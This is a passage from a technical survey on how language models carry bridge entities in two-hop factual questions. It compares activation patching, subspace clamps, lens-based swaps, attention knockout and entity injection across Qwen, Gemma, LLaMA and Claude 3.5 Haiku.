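A lot of irrelevant information reaches the last token of a prompt. Shalev Merin added a sentence about benches in a nearby park to arithmetic word problems and varied the colour of the benches. In Ouro-1.4B, a small model that runs its layers several times, a classifier that compared versions of the same problem identified the colour from the state at the last token in 99–100% of cases. When the number of benches varied instead, the first token of the model's answer changed in at most 2.6% of problems. Testing whether a model uses information therefore requires changing the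 state and observing the answer.

### Moving a state between two prompts

The usual test is activation patching. A researcher takes two prompts that differ only in the source entity, such as the Dallas question and the same question about Oakland, and runs the Oakland prompt first, saving its states. The researcher then runs the Dallas prompt, overwrites the state of one token after one layer with its Oakland counterpart, and lets the remaining layers run. If the model now answers Sacramento, the inserted state carried enough to determine the answer. Over $N$ pairs of a prompt $x$ and a partner $x'$, the success rate for a token and layer is

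$$R(i,l) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{(x,\,x')} \mathbf{1}\left[\,y\big(x;\; h_i^{(l)} \leftarrow h_i^{(l)}(x')\big) = y(x')\right]$$

where $y$ is the model's answer.

Because the two prompts are identical before the city name, the model's activations can differ between the runs only at "Dallas" and "is". The difference that makes the model answer Austin instead of Sacramento must be at one or both of these tokens.

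A patch affects only what the model computes afterwards. If a researcher overwrites "Dallas" after layer 20, the patch cannot remove information that attention in the first 20 layers has already carried from the original "Dallas" to "is". The success rate at layer 20 therefore shows how much the answer still depends on what attention carries between them in later layers. The rate falls as the transfer proceeds. The handoff layer is the first layer at which patching no longer changes the answer.

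Liu and colleagues use noise instead of a partner prompt. They add noise to the source entity's embedding, save the corrupted states, and insert them one at a time into a normal run. They then measure how much probability the correct answer loses:

$$IE(i,l) = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{patch}}^{(i,l)}$$

A large loss after adding noise shows that the state matters but not what it carries, because noise doesn't favor any particular wrong answer. A partner prompt does, and damage alone is unlikely to produce Sacramento. Noise can also fade as it passes through the model. In arithmetic prompts in Qwen2.5-1.5B, Shalev Merin found that replacing a digit with another word changed the last token's state 10–25 times as much, in squared size, as adding noise of comparable magnitude.

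### Controls

A changed answer might only mean that the patch disrupted the model. One check is to patch between two source entities that share a bridge entity. Marseille and Lyon share France, so moving a state from a question about Marseille into one about Lyon should not change the answer from Paris.

Researchers also edit part of a state to find out which of its contents matter. To check whether any edit of that size would have had the same effect, they compare it with an edit in a random direction or, if they are replacing several dimensions, in a random subspace with the same number of dimensions. Replacing the whole state gives a rough upper limit on the effect of a narrower edit. For example, if replacing the whole state changes the answer in 85% of pairs and a narrower edit changes it in 79%, the narrower edit has captured most of what matters at that token. A narrower edit has little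 chance of changing any answers if replacing the whole state changes none.

A subtler problem is that the source entity's name may contain information about the bridge entity. Given only the token embeddings of a city's name, Shalev Merin's decoder picked the right country out of 25 in 38% of cases, compared with 4% by chance. An edit meant to replace the country could therefore also replace part of the city's name, and the model could infer the new country from that part.

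This kind of overlap made a large difference in two-step arithmetic problems. An edit aimed at the intermediate result moved Qwen2.5-7B's answer in 28–35% of pairs. After Shalev Merin removed the directions that the intermediate result shared with a digit copied from the question and with the final answer, the same edit moved the answer in only 1–3% of pairs. The removal also took out roughly half to two-thirds of the intermediate result's own directions, so the low figure doesn't prove that the model doesn't use that result.

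### Cities and countries in Qwen2.5-7B

Shalev Merin's two-hop study gave Qwen2.5-7B, a 28-layer model, three worked examples about other countries and then the prompt "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is". The model correctly gave the capitals of all 25 countries, the country for 97% of 1,083 cities, and the answers to 98% of the two-hop questions. The study kept the 1,038 cities for which the model got both the country and the two-hop question right. It counted whichever of the 25 capitals had the highest-scoring first token as the model's answer.

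The table shows how often replacing a whole state made the model answer with the other country's capital, and how often the decoder identified the country from that state.

| After layer | City token: answer moves | City token: country readable | Last token: answer moves | Last token: country readable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 82–84% | 54% | 0–5% | 25% |
| 8 | 82–84% | 94–96% | 0–5% | 81% |
| 12 | 82–84% | 94–96% | 0–5% | 92–100% |
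| 16 | 72% | 94–96% | 0–5% | 92–100% |
| 20 | 58% | 94–96% | 0–5% | 92–100% |
| 24 | 0% | 94–96% | 100% | 92–100% |

(The city token is the last token of the city's name. Where the study reports one range for several layers, the table repeats it.)

From layer 12 to layer 20, the decoder can identify the country about equally well at both tokens, but only the city token's state has much influence on the answer. By layer 24, only the other token's state does. The decoder can still identify the country from the city token's state in about 95% of cases, but replacing that state no longer affects the answer. Both tokens therefore hold unused copies of the country, at different layers.

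A patch at layer 4 may only replace one city with another, so the high success rate there doesn't mean the model has found the country by then. The decoder scores 54% at that layer, not far above the 38% available from the name alone, which fits this reading.

At layer 20, replacing the city token's state works in 58% of prompts, and replacing the last token's state works in at most 5%. The sum of these rates is at least 19 percentage points below the rate in the early layers, so in some prompts neither replacement is enough by itself. The states of the words between the city and the last token, "is located", may hold part of the information, or the last token may have received only part of it from the city token by layer 20. The study didn't patch the tokens in between, so its results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

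Shalev Merin also inserted the states of other kinds of names at the city token. The state of a country's name changed the answer to that country's capital in 96–100% of cases at layers 4–16, more often than another city's state did. The state of a person's name changed it to the capital of the person's country of birth in 63–70% of cases, even though the prompt is about where a city is located. Later tokens seem to take a country from this position largely regardless of what kind of entity supplied it.

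### Replacing only the country

To test the country separately from everything else in the state, Shalev Merin averaged the states of each country's cities and subtracted the overall mean. The 25 resulting vectors span a subspace of 24 dimensions, out of 3,584 in the full state. If the columns of $U$ are perpendicular unit vectors spanning that subspace, the edit is

$$h \leftarrow h + UU^{\top}(h' - h)$$

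where $h'$ is the partner's state. This replaces the part of the state that varies with the country and leaves the rest alone. Shalev Merin calls it a clamp and applied it after layers 8, 12 and 16 in the same run. The subspace excluded any directions shared with the embeddings of the cities' names, which cost only about 1% of it, and came from a different half of the cities than the one being edited.

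At the city token, the clamp changed the answer to the other country's capital in 79% of 1,038 pairs, and replacing the whole state at the same three layers did so in 85%. Clamping a random subspace or the subspace of the names did so in 0%. For pairs from the same country, the answer changed no more often than under a random edit. Inserting a person's country in the same way changed the answer in 52% of cases, compared with 76% for the person's whole state. At the last token, every version of the edit had a 0% success rate, even replacing the whole state.

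The controls with the names make it unlikely that the clamp merely changes which city the question is about. But since each of the 25 countries has one capital, averages by country are also averages by capital. If Qwen had already worked out Paris at the token for Lyon, the subspace would contain Paris along with France, and the clamp would still succeed.

An experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* takes the bridge entity's state from a neutral sentence such as "This is about Japan". That sentence asks for no attribute, so its state cannot hold an answer worked out for a particular question, although it may hold familiar associations. The experiment edited one of Qwen2.5's facts, then inserted an entity's state at the end of the description. The right entity's state raised accuracy on two-hop questions from 21–28% to 54–55%, while the state of the old entity or an unrelated one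 gave at most 20%.

Shalev Merin also tried the clamp on small transformers trained on an artificial puzzle, where the experimenter controls whether the answer requires an intermediate value that never appears in the text. In all five models whose puzzle required the value, applying the clamp eight tokens before the end, where a separate search had located the value, changed the answer. It succeeded 60–98 percentage points more often than a random edit. In control models whose puzzle didn't require the value, the clamp detected no use of it. In the models that required it, a probe could also decode the value from the filler tokens in between, with an accuracy of 0.63–1.00, but the clamp detected no use of those copies.

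### Swapping Texas for California in Gemma

Zahedi and colleagues edit a state with the directions of two words and need no partner prompt. Let $\hat d_o$ be the direction of the old word and $\hat d_n$ that of the new word, both of length one, and let $c$ be the dot product of the state $h$ with $\hat d_o$. Their swap is

$$h' = h - c\,\hat d_o + s\,|c|\,\hat d_n$$

The number $c$ is the size of the state's component along the direction for "Texas". The edit removes this component and adds one $s$ times as large along the direction for "California". The experiments on two-hop questions use $s = 4$. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* describes a milder version, which swaps the state's coordinates along the two directions and leaves everything perpendicular to both unchanged.

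They tried the swap in Gemma on the same U.S. and world questions they had used to compare the lenses. On the Dallas question, the model originally gave Austin a probability of 92%. After a layer-21 swap at the "Dallas" token, it gave Sacramento 89%.

| Edit | U.S. pairs | World pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Swap the state or country at the city token, Jacobian lens directions | 92% | 98% |
| The same swap with logit lens directions | 38% | 25% |
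| Swap the name of the city at the city token | 65% | 85% |
| Swap the state or country at the last token | at most 8% | at most 22% |

Edits in random directions never succeeded. The two highest success rates, at layer 21 for the U.S. pairs and layer 18 for the world pairs, match the rates from copying the city token's whole state from the other prompt. The samples are small. The 40 U.S. pairs come from only 25 questions, and the 95% interval around their 92% success rate runs from 82% to 100%.

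This swap avoids the problem with capitals in the Qwen clamp because it replaces the direction for "Texas" with the direction for "California" and doesn't directly target either capital. Making the swap at the city token at layer 21 changes the answer to Sacramento. The model must not yet have settled on Austin at that token, since otherwise changing the state there should have left the answer the same. Swapping Texas for California also worked better than swapping Dallas for Oakland, which suggests that later computation depends more directly on the state than on the city's name.

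An experimenter using the logit lens's directions would have wrongly concluded that the city token's state usually has no influence on the answer. Even the Jacobian lens's directions fail for some kinds of word. In prompts asking for antonyms, Zahedi and colleagues found that copying the word's whole state from another prompt changed the answer in 80% of cases, while a swap using the lens's directions almost never did. The lens couldn't read most of those words at their own tokens, so its directions for them were probably wrong.

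### The handoff at layer 25

To find the layer at which the city token stops affecting the answer, Zahedi and colleagues copied whole states from the Oakland question into the Dallas question, one layer at a time. Copying the state at "Dallas" changed the answer only up to layer 24, and copying the state at "is" changed it only from layer 25 on.

The two results fit together because only these two columns differ between the prompts. Once "Dallas" no longer affects the answer, the state at "is" has to contain everything that separates Austin from Sacramento. A copy made after layer 24 can still influence attention in layer 25, but a copy made after layer 25 cannot. Attention in layer 25 must therefore still take something decisive from the city token, even if earlier layers have already moved part of the information.

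Gemma's handoff is at a relative depth of 0.74. Qwen's is between layers 20 and 24 of 28, or 0.71 to 0.86. Qwen's success rate at the city token declines gradually, from 82–84% to 72% and then 58%, but these are averages over many cities, so individual prompts could each switch abruptly at a different layer.

In Gemma, the handoff for single-fact questions, such as one about the capital of Russia, came at layer 22, three layers earlier than in the Dallas question. The model may need the three extra layers to resolve the first hop, but the single-fact prompts also had a different format, with five worked examples.

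In the Dallas question, Texas is readable at "is" from layer 23, two layers before the handoff. Copying the whole hidden state from the Oakland question at layer 23 or 24 doesn't change the answer. After the handoff, copying the whole hidden state produces the Oakland question's answer, but swapping only Texas for California does not. When the swap was made at "is" in layer 25 of the model on the Dallas question, the model answered "California", so the edit affected the output, but the model named the new US state without going on to its capital.

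Zahedi and colleagues conclude that the model computes the capital from the copy of Texas at the city token, not the one at the last token. This is some evidence against the standard account, in which the model first moves the bridge entity to the last token and then uses it there to retrieve the final attribute.

### The earlier experiment in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey and colleagues ran the experiment that swapped Texas for California. They built a more interpretable stand-in for Claude 3.5 Haiku by replacing the neurons of its MLPs with 30 million features, many of which respond to a recognisable concept. For the Dallas question, they traced which features influenced the answer and grouped them under labels such as "Dallas", "Texas", "capital", "say a capital" and "say Austin".

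They then tested the groups in Haiku itself. Suppressing the "Dallas" group weakened the "Texas" group, left "say a capital" mostly unaffected, and made Haiku name other state capitals. Suppressing "say a capital" made it give answers that weren't capitals. When they suppressed the "Texas" group and activated the "California" features from the Oakland question, Haiku answered Sacramento. Similar replacements with places that aren't U.S. states sometimes required a stronger intervention.

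Lindsey and colleagues define this intervention by groups of features, which can span more than one token, and don't specify a single token that it edits. The result is good evidence that Haiku uses Texas as an intermediate step in producing "Austin", but it doesn't establish whether that happens at "Dallas" or at "is".

Lindsey and colleagues did compare tokens in their study of rhyming poems. Haiku's features for "rabbit" were active at the line break before the line that ends in that word. The researchers suppressed "rabbit" and promoted "green" at one token at a time, and the edit affected the final word only when they made it at the line break. Running the same test on each token of the Dallas question would have shown more directly where Haiku uses Texas.

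*LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) extends the experiment beyond one prompt. It automates the grouping of features and found a group for the intermediate step in 97 of 100 questions about capitals. Suppressing that group lowered the probability of the correct answer, and doubling its activity raised it, including on questions the model had answered wrongly. These edits also act on groups of features, so they don't show at which token the bridge entity is used.

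### When changing the last token has no effect

In Qwen, the clamp's lack of effect at the last token adds little to the other results. Replacing the whole state there does nothing at those layers, so replacing 24 of its dimensions was unlikely to have an effect. Shalev Merin notes that the clamp result excludes only one special case. Editing part of a state can produce an unnatural combination that activates normally dormant directions, which can change the answer even when replacing the whole state would not. Beyond excluding that case, a null result from a partial edit is informative only if a comparable edit is known to work, and before the handoff there is none at the last token.

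The whole-state result is more informative, but its interpretation depends on what the later layers do after the patch. Suppose the original question is about Lyon, and a researcher overwrites the last token's state after layer 12 with a state from a question about a Japanese city. The city token still represents Lyon and France, so over the next ten layers or so, attention can copy France to the last token again, and the model answers Paris. The null result therefore shows that the early copy of the country doesn't determine the answer while the city token remains available. The early copy could still make a small contribution that the later copy outweighs. Measuring the probabilities of Paris and Tokyo might reveal this contribution, which counting changed answers would miss.

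The Qwen measurements also omit the layers that matter most for the standard account. Replacing the last token's state has almost no effect at layer 20 and a complete effect at layer 24, when the second hop is already done. If the last token receives the country in layer 21 and uses it in layer 22, neither measurement would detect it. So the study shows that a country being readable at layer 12 is not evidence that the model uses it there, but it doesn't rule out a brief use of the country at the last token just before the capital appears.

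Gemma provides a stronger test because the swap at the last token also failed after the handoff, when the whole state does control the answer. One explanation is that attention in layer 25 extracts the capital, or something close to it, directly from the city token. The Texas representation at "is" would then be a by-product. Geva and colleagues found similar extraction for single facts.

It is also possible that the model uses Texas at the last token, but too quickly for this test to detect. Within a layer, attention acts first and the MLP acts on the result. The attention sublayer of layer 25 could bring information about Texas to the last token, and the MLP of the same layer could begin turning it into Austin before the state that the researchers edit exists. An edit between the two sublayers would test this.

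The swap may also have used the wrong direction. The two lenses' directions for a word grow similar in the upper layers, so a swap at the last token may mainly make the model output "California", as it did on the Dallas question. If the model looks up capitals from a different representation of the state, the swap would have left that representation unchanged.

Shalev Merin's arithmetic study shows how to stop a model from restoring what an edit removes. It replaced the states of all five tokens between an intermediate equation and the answer position, after every layer at once. In pairs designed to detect a carried intermediate result, this produced the predicted answer in only 0.2–0.3% of cases, compared with 88–90% when the study replaced the token of the number that differed. A comparable test for cities would hold the last token's country at the partner's value through every layer from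 20 to 23 in Qwen and leave the city token unchanged. If the answer still didn't change, that would greatly strengthen the case against a second hop that starts from the country at the last token.

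## Timing the transfer from the description to the answer position

The handoff layer shows where the transfer ends but not where it begins. In Gemma, attention could have been moving information from "Dallas" to "is" for many layers before layer 25 moved the last decisive part. To find out when later tokens receive the bridge entity, researchers either block attention in chosen layers or insert the entity at a chosen layer and check whether it still affects the answer.

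### Attention knockout

In each attention head of layer $l$, token $r$ gives token $c$ the weight

$$A_{rc}^{(l)} = \frac{\exp\left(s_{rc}^{(l)} + M_{rc}^{(l)}\right)}{\sum_{c'}\exp\left(s_{rc'}^{(l)} + M_{rc'}^{(l)}\right)}$$

where $s$ is a score for how well the two tokens match and $M$ is a mask. The mask is normally 0 for earlier tokens and $-\infty$ for later ones, which is how the model keeps attention from looking ahead. Attention knockout, the method behind Geva and colleagues' results on single facts, sets $M_{rc} = -\infty$ for one more pair of tokens in every head of a layer. Token $r$ then receives nothing from token $c$ in that layer.

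Geva and colleagues block attention in a window of neighbouring layers, nine of 48 in GPT-2 and five of 28 in GPT-J, because information may already have crossed in an earlier layer. Biran and colleagues stop "is" from attending to "Imagine" in seven layers at a time. If the model then no longer gives the right answer, they count those layers as carrying critical information.

In this prompt, "is" comes directly after "Imagine", so any information the prediction uses from "Imagine" moves directly between these two positions. Only the layers where this happens are unknown. With a longer title, "is" could also attend to the title's earlier tokens.

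A knockout doesn't show which information moved from "Imagine" to "is". The state at "Imagine" holds both the song's name and John Lennon. The same knockout would also break the answer if the model carried only the song's name to "is" and completed both hops there.

Blocking attention to one token also changes a head's other attention weights, because they must still add up to one. If a head gave "Imagine" a weight of 0.6, blocking it multiplies every other weight by $1/(1-0.6) = 2.5$. The answer may change because information about "Imagine" is missing or because the other tokens now have too much weight.

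A seven-layer window also covers 22% of a model with 32 layers but only 9% of LLaMA 3 70B, so the same information can pass through more layers outside the window in the larger model.

### Three methods in one detection rate

Biran and colleagues report the knockout only in combination with two decoders applied at the answer position. One is Patchscopes. The other projects each attention and MLP update into the vocabulary and counts a hit if the bridge entity ranks first. A query counts as detected if any of the three methods gives a hit, and the reported layer is where the first hit occurs. For correctly answered queries, the combined results compare with those of Patchscopes alone as follows.

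| Model | Layers | Any method | Mean first layer | Patchscopes alone | Mean first layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 2 7B | 32 | 86% | 12.8 | 41% | 15.3 |
| LLaMA 2 13B | 40 | 82% | 15.5 | 34% | 18.2 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 32 | 78% | 10.2 | 37% | 14.3 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 80 | 90% | 29.1 | 46% | 35.2 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 32 | 97% | 11.9 | 75% | 11.4 |
| Pythia 12B | 36 | 94% | 11.2 | 66% | 12.2 |

The combined rate is at least as high as that of the most successful method. In LLaMA 2 13B, Patchscopes accounts for 34 of the 82 percentage points. The other 48 must come from the knockout and the vocabulary projection, but the combined rate doesn't show how much each contributes. The 82% therefore can't be taken as the share of queries in which blocking attention changed the answer.

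The three methods also provide different kinds of evidence. A knockout that changes the answer shows that attention between the two tokens matters. The decoders show only that the bridge entity is readable at "is". The model may not use it there, as Shalev Merin's results for Qwen2.5-7B illustrate. Biran and colleagues describe their results as lower bounds, which is reasonable if the question is whether any relevant information moves between the tokens. But the combined rate could overestimate how often the model moves the bridge entity and then uses it.

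Combining methods also changes the average layer of first detection. For any one query, adding a method can only move the first detection earlier. The average can still rise, as it does in Pythia 6.9B, because it now includes queries that Patchscopes missed. In the four LLaMA models, the average falls by 2.5 to 6 layers.

All six averages lie at a relative depth of 0.31 to 0.40, so the first sign of a transfer typically appears somewhat below the middle of the model. The transfer may continue well beyond that point, because the first window that changes the answer may overlap with only the transfer's first layer or two.

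### Injecting the bridge entity

Researchers can also supply the bridge entity and test how late in the layers it still helps. *Memory Injections* (2023) used an early version of this method with prompts such as "The largest coral reef system in the world is located off the coast of". It injected the words "The Great Barrier Reef" into one attention layer at a time, at strengths from 1 to 15, and measured how much the probability of the correct next word rose.

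*Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* also times the transfer in unedited models by injecting an entity's hidden state at the end of the description. For a question about the head of state of a person's country, it takes the hidden state of "Japan" in "This is about Japan" after layer $t$ and inserts it after the same layer in the two-hop question. Accuracy on a prompt that names Japan in place of the description serves as a ceiling, because that prompt requires only the second hop.

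| Model | No injection | Best injection | Entity named | Layers where injection works |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 6% | 20% | 34% | 2–10 |
| Llama-3-8B | 3% | 26% | 33% | 0–10 |
| Qwen3-8B | 4% | 20% | 22% | 6–12 |

After these layers, accuracy falls back towards the level without injection. The same study found a sharper contrast in Qwen3-4B after training it on an invented "holiday destination" relation. Injection at layers 8–16 raised second-hop accuracy from 10% to 80%, but accuracy reached at most 17% with injection from layer 24 on.

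The ceilings in the table are low because the study kept questions whose second fact the model might not know, and scored each description on a single wording. The best injection reaches 59–91% of the ceiling, but the models reach part of that without any injection. The improvement from injection is 50% of the improvement from naming the entity in Qwen2.5-7B, 77% in Llama-3-8B and 89% in Qwen3-8B. These shares are rough, since they come from 200 questions for each Qwen model and 120 for Llama.

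Only the upper end of each range is much help in timing the transfer. At layer 0, the state of "Japan" is little more than the word itself. Injecting it there works in Llama-3-8B because the remaining layers can still turn the word into a representation of the country, which can then pass from the end of the description to later tokens at much higher layers.

Multi-word names may need a few layers of processing before injection works. The layer-0 state at the end of "New Zealand" represents only "Zealand", and the two-hop question it is injected into doesn't contain the word "New" for later layers to attend to. This could be why the range in Qwen3-8B starts at layer 6, although Llama-3-8B doesn't show the same delay.

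The study concludes that the second hop starts reading the bridge entity in the middle layers and cannot use an entity that arrives later. It calls the layers where this reading happens the reading window.

### Finding where reading ends

To find the other end of the window, the same study blocks attention to the end of the description in every layer from $l$ upward, leaving all other attention intact. The block applies to every token after the description, so no token in between can read the entity from there and relay it to the answer position. *Attend First, Consolidate Later* (2024) used an earlier, less selective version of this method, skipping the attention sublayers entirely from a chosen layer up.

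Let $K(l)$ be the share of originally correct answers that survive when the block starts at layer $l$. The study places the end of reading at

$$l_{\text{end}} = \min\{\,l : K(l) \ge 0.9\,\}$$

and measured it on 277 correctly answered questions for Qwen2.5-7B, 246 for Llama-3-8B and 242 for Qwen3-8B.

| Model | Layers | End of reading | Relative depth | Answers kept | Answers kept with a cut two layers earlier |
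|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 28 | 24 | 0.86 | 99% | 86% |
| Llama-3-8B | 32 | 18 | 0.56 | 95% | 84% |
| Qwen3-8B | 36 | 26 | 0.72 | 93% | 81% |

With a threshold of 80% instead of 90%, reading would end at least two layers earlier in all three models. For Qwen2.5-7B, the estimate of layer 24 agrees well with the patching results, in which the city token loses its remaining influence between layers 20 and 24.

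Starting the block in the early layers removes only 40–48% of the correct answers, even though later tokens can then take almost nothing from the end of the description. For the rest, the model may default to a popular answer, rely on a shortcut, or use other tokens of the description. In a question about the figure skater Yulia Lipnitskaya, for example, later tokens can still attend to "Yulia".

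This makes the 90% rule more lenient than it looks. If only 40–48% of the answers depend on the description end, losing 10% of all answers means losing 21–25% of the dependent ones. Qwen2.5-7B stays far from that limit because it loses only 1% of its answers with a cut from layer 24. Qwen3-8B loses 7% with a cut from layer 26, which is roughly a sixth of the answers that need the description end, so some reading evidently continues after the layer that the rule marks as its end.

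### Why injection can fail long before reading ends

In Qwen2.5-7B, injection works up to layer 10 and reading ends at layer 24. The two results are compatible if the transfer is gradual. Let $F(l)$ be the share of the needed information that later tokens have taken from the description end by layer $l$. An entity injected after layer $t$ can supply at most the remaining share, $1-F(t)$. A cut from layer $l$ leaves the model with $F(l-1)$. If a correct answer requires a share $\theta$, then

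$$\text{injection works while } F(t) \le 1-\theta, \qquad \text{the cut is harmless once } F(l-1) \ge \theta.$$

Suppose $\theta = 0.8$. Injection fails as soon as later tokens have received more than 20% of the information, but cutting does damage until they have received 80%. Any $\theta$ above 0.5 makes injection fail before cutting becomes harmless. Information in a neural network doesn't add up so neatly, but the example shows that injection measures when the transfer is near its start and cutting measures when it is near its end.

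A late injection also does not remove information that later tokens have already received. If "is" has received the person's name or a wrong country by layer 12, that information stays there and competes with Japan.

Gradual transfer is probably not the whole explanation, though. If a replacement at the description end simply came too late after layer 10, Shalev Merin's patches in Qwen2.5-7B should have failed at layers 16 and 20, but they still changed most answers. Those patches used states from another question of the same form, whereas the injected state came from a sentence that wasn't a question. By layer 16, the state at the description end may contain information from earlier words, such as "head of state", that later layers need. An injected state would lack this information unless it was injected early enough for the remaining layers to add it.

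The experiments also differed in their questions. Shalev Merin used only questions the model answered correctly, while the injection experiment mostly used questions it got wrong. Layer 10 is therefore better interpreted as the limit for this kind of injection than as the layer where reading begins.

A training experiment in *Write Facts the Way Models Read Them* supports the view that the later layers of the window matter. The experiment trained Qwen2.5-7B on changed facts while also training the state at the end of the description to move closer to the new entity's state at one chosen layer. When that layer was 10, the match had weakened by layer 24, and accuracy on two-hop questions was 57–59%. When it was 24, the two states still matched at layer 24, and accuracy was 71%.

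### Several numbers for one transfer

For LLaMA 3 8B, the published measurements would support quite different statements about when the transfer happens. Biran and colleagues first detect it at layer 10 on average. Injection works up to layer 10, and the attention cut puts the end of reading at layer 18. On single facts, *Relation Before Entity* found that control over the answer switches from the entity's token to the last token at layers 20–22. (The injection and cut experiments used the chat-tuned version of the model.)

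A range of layers, reported with the procedure that produced each end, describes the transfer more accurately than a single layer, because the experiments measure different things. One number is the first layer where a transfer can be detected, another is the last layer where inserting a state from elsewhere still helps, and another is the layer after which the intervention no longer changes most answers. Their average would be around layer 15, which none of the experiments identifies as special. Even a sharp transfer in a single prompt, like Gemma's at layer 25, marks only the last decisive step.

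The kind of information that reaches the last token may also change across layers. In *Relation Before Entity*, moving the last token's state between single-fact prompts in Llama-3-8B could transfer the relation from layer 10 but the entity only from layer 20. The state at "Imagine" can hold traces of "spouse" and "performer", so an early knockout may sometimes break an answer by removing information about the relations rather than the bridge entity. Biran and colleagues say they don't account for the role of the relations.

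Models differ in how much the early layers at the last token matter. Liu and colleagues found that in GPT-J, intervening on those layers had a stronger effect than intervening at the subject's token, and the effect grew with the number of hops. In Llama3-8B, the effect was much weaker at the last token than at the subject's token.

### Redundant and non-contiguous retrieval

Blocking a window of layers can also fail to reveal a real transfer, because other layers may compensate. *The Hydra Effect* (2023), a study that included factual recall, found that when researchers disable one attention layer, another can make up for it. Blocking seven layers may therefore leave the answer intact even though those layers normally carry the information.

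Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for the layers a model needs at an entity's own tokens. They used 2,000 single-fact prompts each for LLaMA 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. One prompt is "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the models complete with "German".

Hochman and colleagues first froze the entity's state after a given layer and copied it into all higher layers at the same tokens. The earliest layer at which this preserved the answer averaged 4.6 in LLaMA and 8.0 in Qwen. Work on the entity can therefore finish early, even though later tokens still use the result. When the researchers replaced the entity's state above that layer with another entity's, the models failed in more than 99% of cases.

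They then searched for a minimal path, a set of layers from which none can be removed. At every skipped layer, the entity's tokens held states from a prompt about someone else, such as Bill Gates, so anything later tokens took from a skipped layer would point to English. For the Merkel prompt, the search could skip from the input to layer 4 and from there to layer 8. Of the minimal paths, 33% of LLaMA's and 79% of Qwen's skipped at least one layer. When the search could continue into higher layers, it found another working path for 80% of LLaMA's prompts and 83% of Qwen's.

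Reading was also spread across layers. When Hochman and colleagues supplied only the finished state, from the end of the path upward, and kept the other entity's states in the layers below, LLaMA failed on 44.5% of prompts and Qwen on 56%. When they supplied the finished state at every layer, the failure rates were 37% and 63%. Later tokens seem to need the entity in different forms at different layers, which is another reason to be careful with an injection at one layer.

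In 50% of LLaMA's original paths and 64% of Qwen's, at least one layer on the path had to pass information directly to later tokens. About 15% of all paths needed such a transfer at layer 0, before the model could have retrieved the attribute. These early transfers may carry the entity's name.

If two-hop questions work similarly, results from blocking a single window of layers can be misleading. The model may transfer the bridge entity partly in layer 5 and partly in layer 15, and no seven-layer window covers both. Blocking a window that contains one transfer may not change the answer if another transfer outside it is sufficient. Even when the answer does change, the window may contain only one of several necessary steps.

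It is uncertain how far this carries over to two-hop questions, because the prompts name their entity and so have no first hop. The search was greedy and could have missed other paths, and Hochman and colleagues don't know whether the models use the alternative paths in normal runs. The depth of those paths also depends on the method. LLaMA's alternative paths ended on average at layer 13.9 when the skipped layers received another entity's state, and at layer 17.7 when they received a frozen state of the right entity.

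For two-hop questions, a more direct test would let later tokens attend to the last token of the description only between layers $a$ and $b$, and record accuracy for every pair $(a, b)$. If layers 5–11 and layers 15–21 were each enough on their own, the model would have redundant ways to transfer the bridge entity. If only a wide range such as 5–21 worked, later tokens would need to read the bridge entity repeatedly.

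## Finding where the final attribute appears and whether the bridge comes first

Knowing when information moves from "Imagine" to "is" does not show whether it represents John Lennon, which later layers then use to find Yoko Ono, or already represents Yoko Ono. Researchers have tried to tell these cases apart by finding the first layer where the final attribute appears and checking whether the bridge entity appears before it.

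### The final attribute at the answer position

Biran and colleagues looked for the final attribute at the answer position with Patchscopes, which uses a model to decode one of its own states into text. Across their six models, it recovered the attribute in 71–86% of correctly answered queries. On average, it first succeeded 38–51% of the way up the layers, so the attribute usually becomes readable near the middle of the model.

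They also looked for the layers that push the answer towards the output. They projected each attention and MLP update at the answer position into the vocabulary and checked whether the top-ranked token was $y_1$, the first token of the text that the model went on to generate. For an MLP update, the condition is

$$\arg\max_w\,\left[W_U\,\mathrm{norm}\left(m_N^{(l)}\right)\right]_w = y_1$$

An update that meets this condition promotes the answer. For the 554 queries that LLaMA 2 13B answered correctly, the results were as follows.

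| Event | Token | Share of queries | Mean first layer (of 40) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bridge entity readable | Description end | 49% | 7.7 |
| Final attribute readable | Answer position | 71% | 16.9 |
| Bridge entity readable | Answer position | 34% | 18.2 |
| Attention update promotes the answer | Answer position | 29% | 32.0 |
| MLP update promotes the answer | Answer position | 69% | 33.1 |

In all six models, MLP updates promoted the answer in more queries than attention updates did. Biran and colleagues conclude that MLPs contribute more to producing the predicted token, though attention promotes it often enough to suggest more than one pathway.

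### From readable to promoted

In LLaMA 2 13B, about 15 layers separate the point where the answer is first readable from the point where an update first promotes it. Part of the gap comes from the tests. In Patchscopes, a state from layer 17 that enters the second run at layer 5 gets another 35 layers of processing, so it only has to contain enough information for those layers to produce Yoko Ono's name. The projection gives an update no further processing and considers one update at a time. It would miss the answer if ten layers each added a little in the direction of "Yoko" but no single update ranked it first.

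The layer at which the final attribute appears also depends on the threshold. In Zahedi and colleagues' heatmap of the Dallas question in Gemma, "Austin" enters the Jacobian lens's top five at the answer position at layer 26 but becomes the top word only at layer 31. "Dallas" ranks first in between. Yet according to their patching experiment, the state at that token already determines the answer from layer 25.

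A more serious problem is that the second run may add the answer itself, just as it can add a missing bridge entity. If the state at "is" holds John Lennon and the request for a spouse, the second run may produce "Yoko Ono" even though the first run had not yet resolved the answer at that point. Biran and colleagues' back-patching experiments show that extra layers can have this effect: returning a late state to an earlier layer of the same prompt corrects some wrong answers. The average of 16.9 may therefore place the second hop too early. One could check this by inserting each state only at its own layer or higher, so that the second run has no more layers left than the first run had.

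A readable attribute also doesn't always reach the output. Patchscopes recovered the right answer from the answer position in 33% of the queries that LLaMA 2 13B answered wrongly.

### A bridge entity that appears after the answer

At the answer position of LLaMA 2 13B, the bridge entity first becomes readable at layer 18.2 on average, slightly later than the final attribute. The bridge entity also appears later in both LLaMA 3 models, but it appears first in the other three models. Using different two-hop questions, Liu and colleagues also found that the bridge entity appears later in Llama 3 8B, at layer 11.8 on average, compared with 10.1 for the answer.

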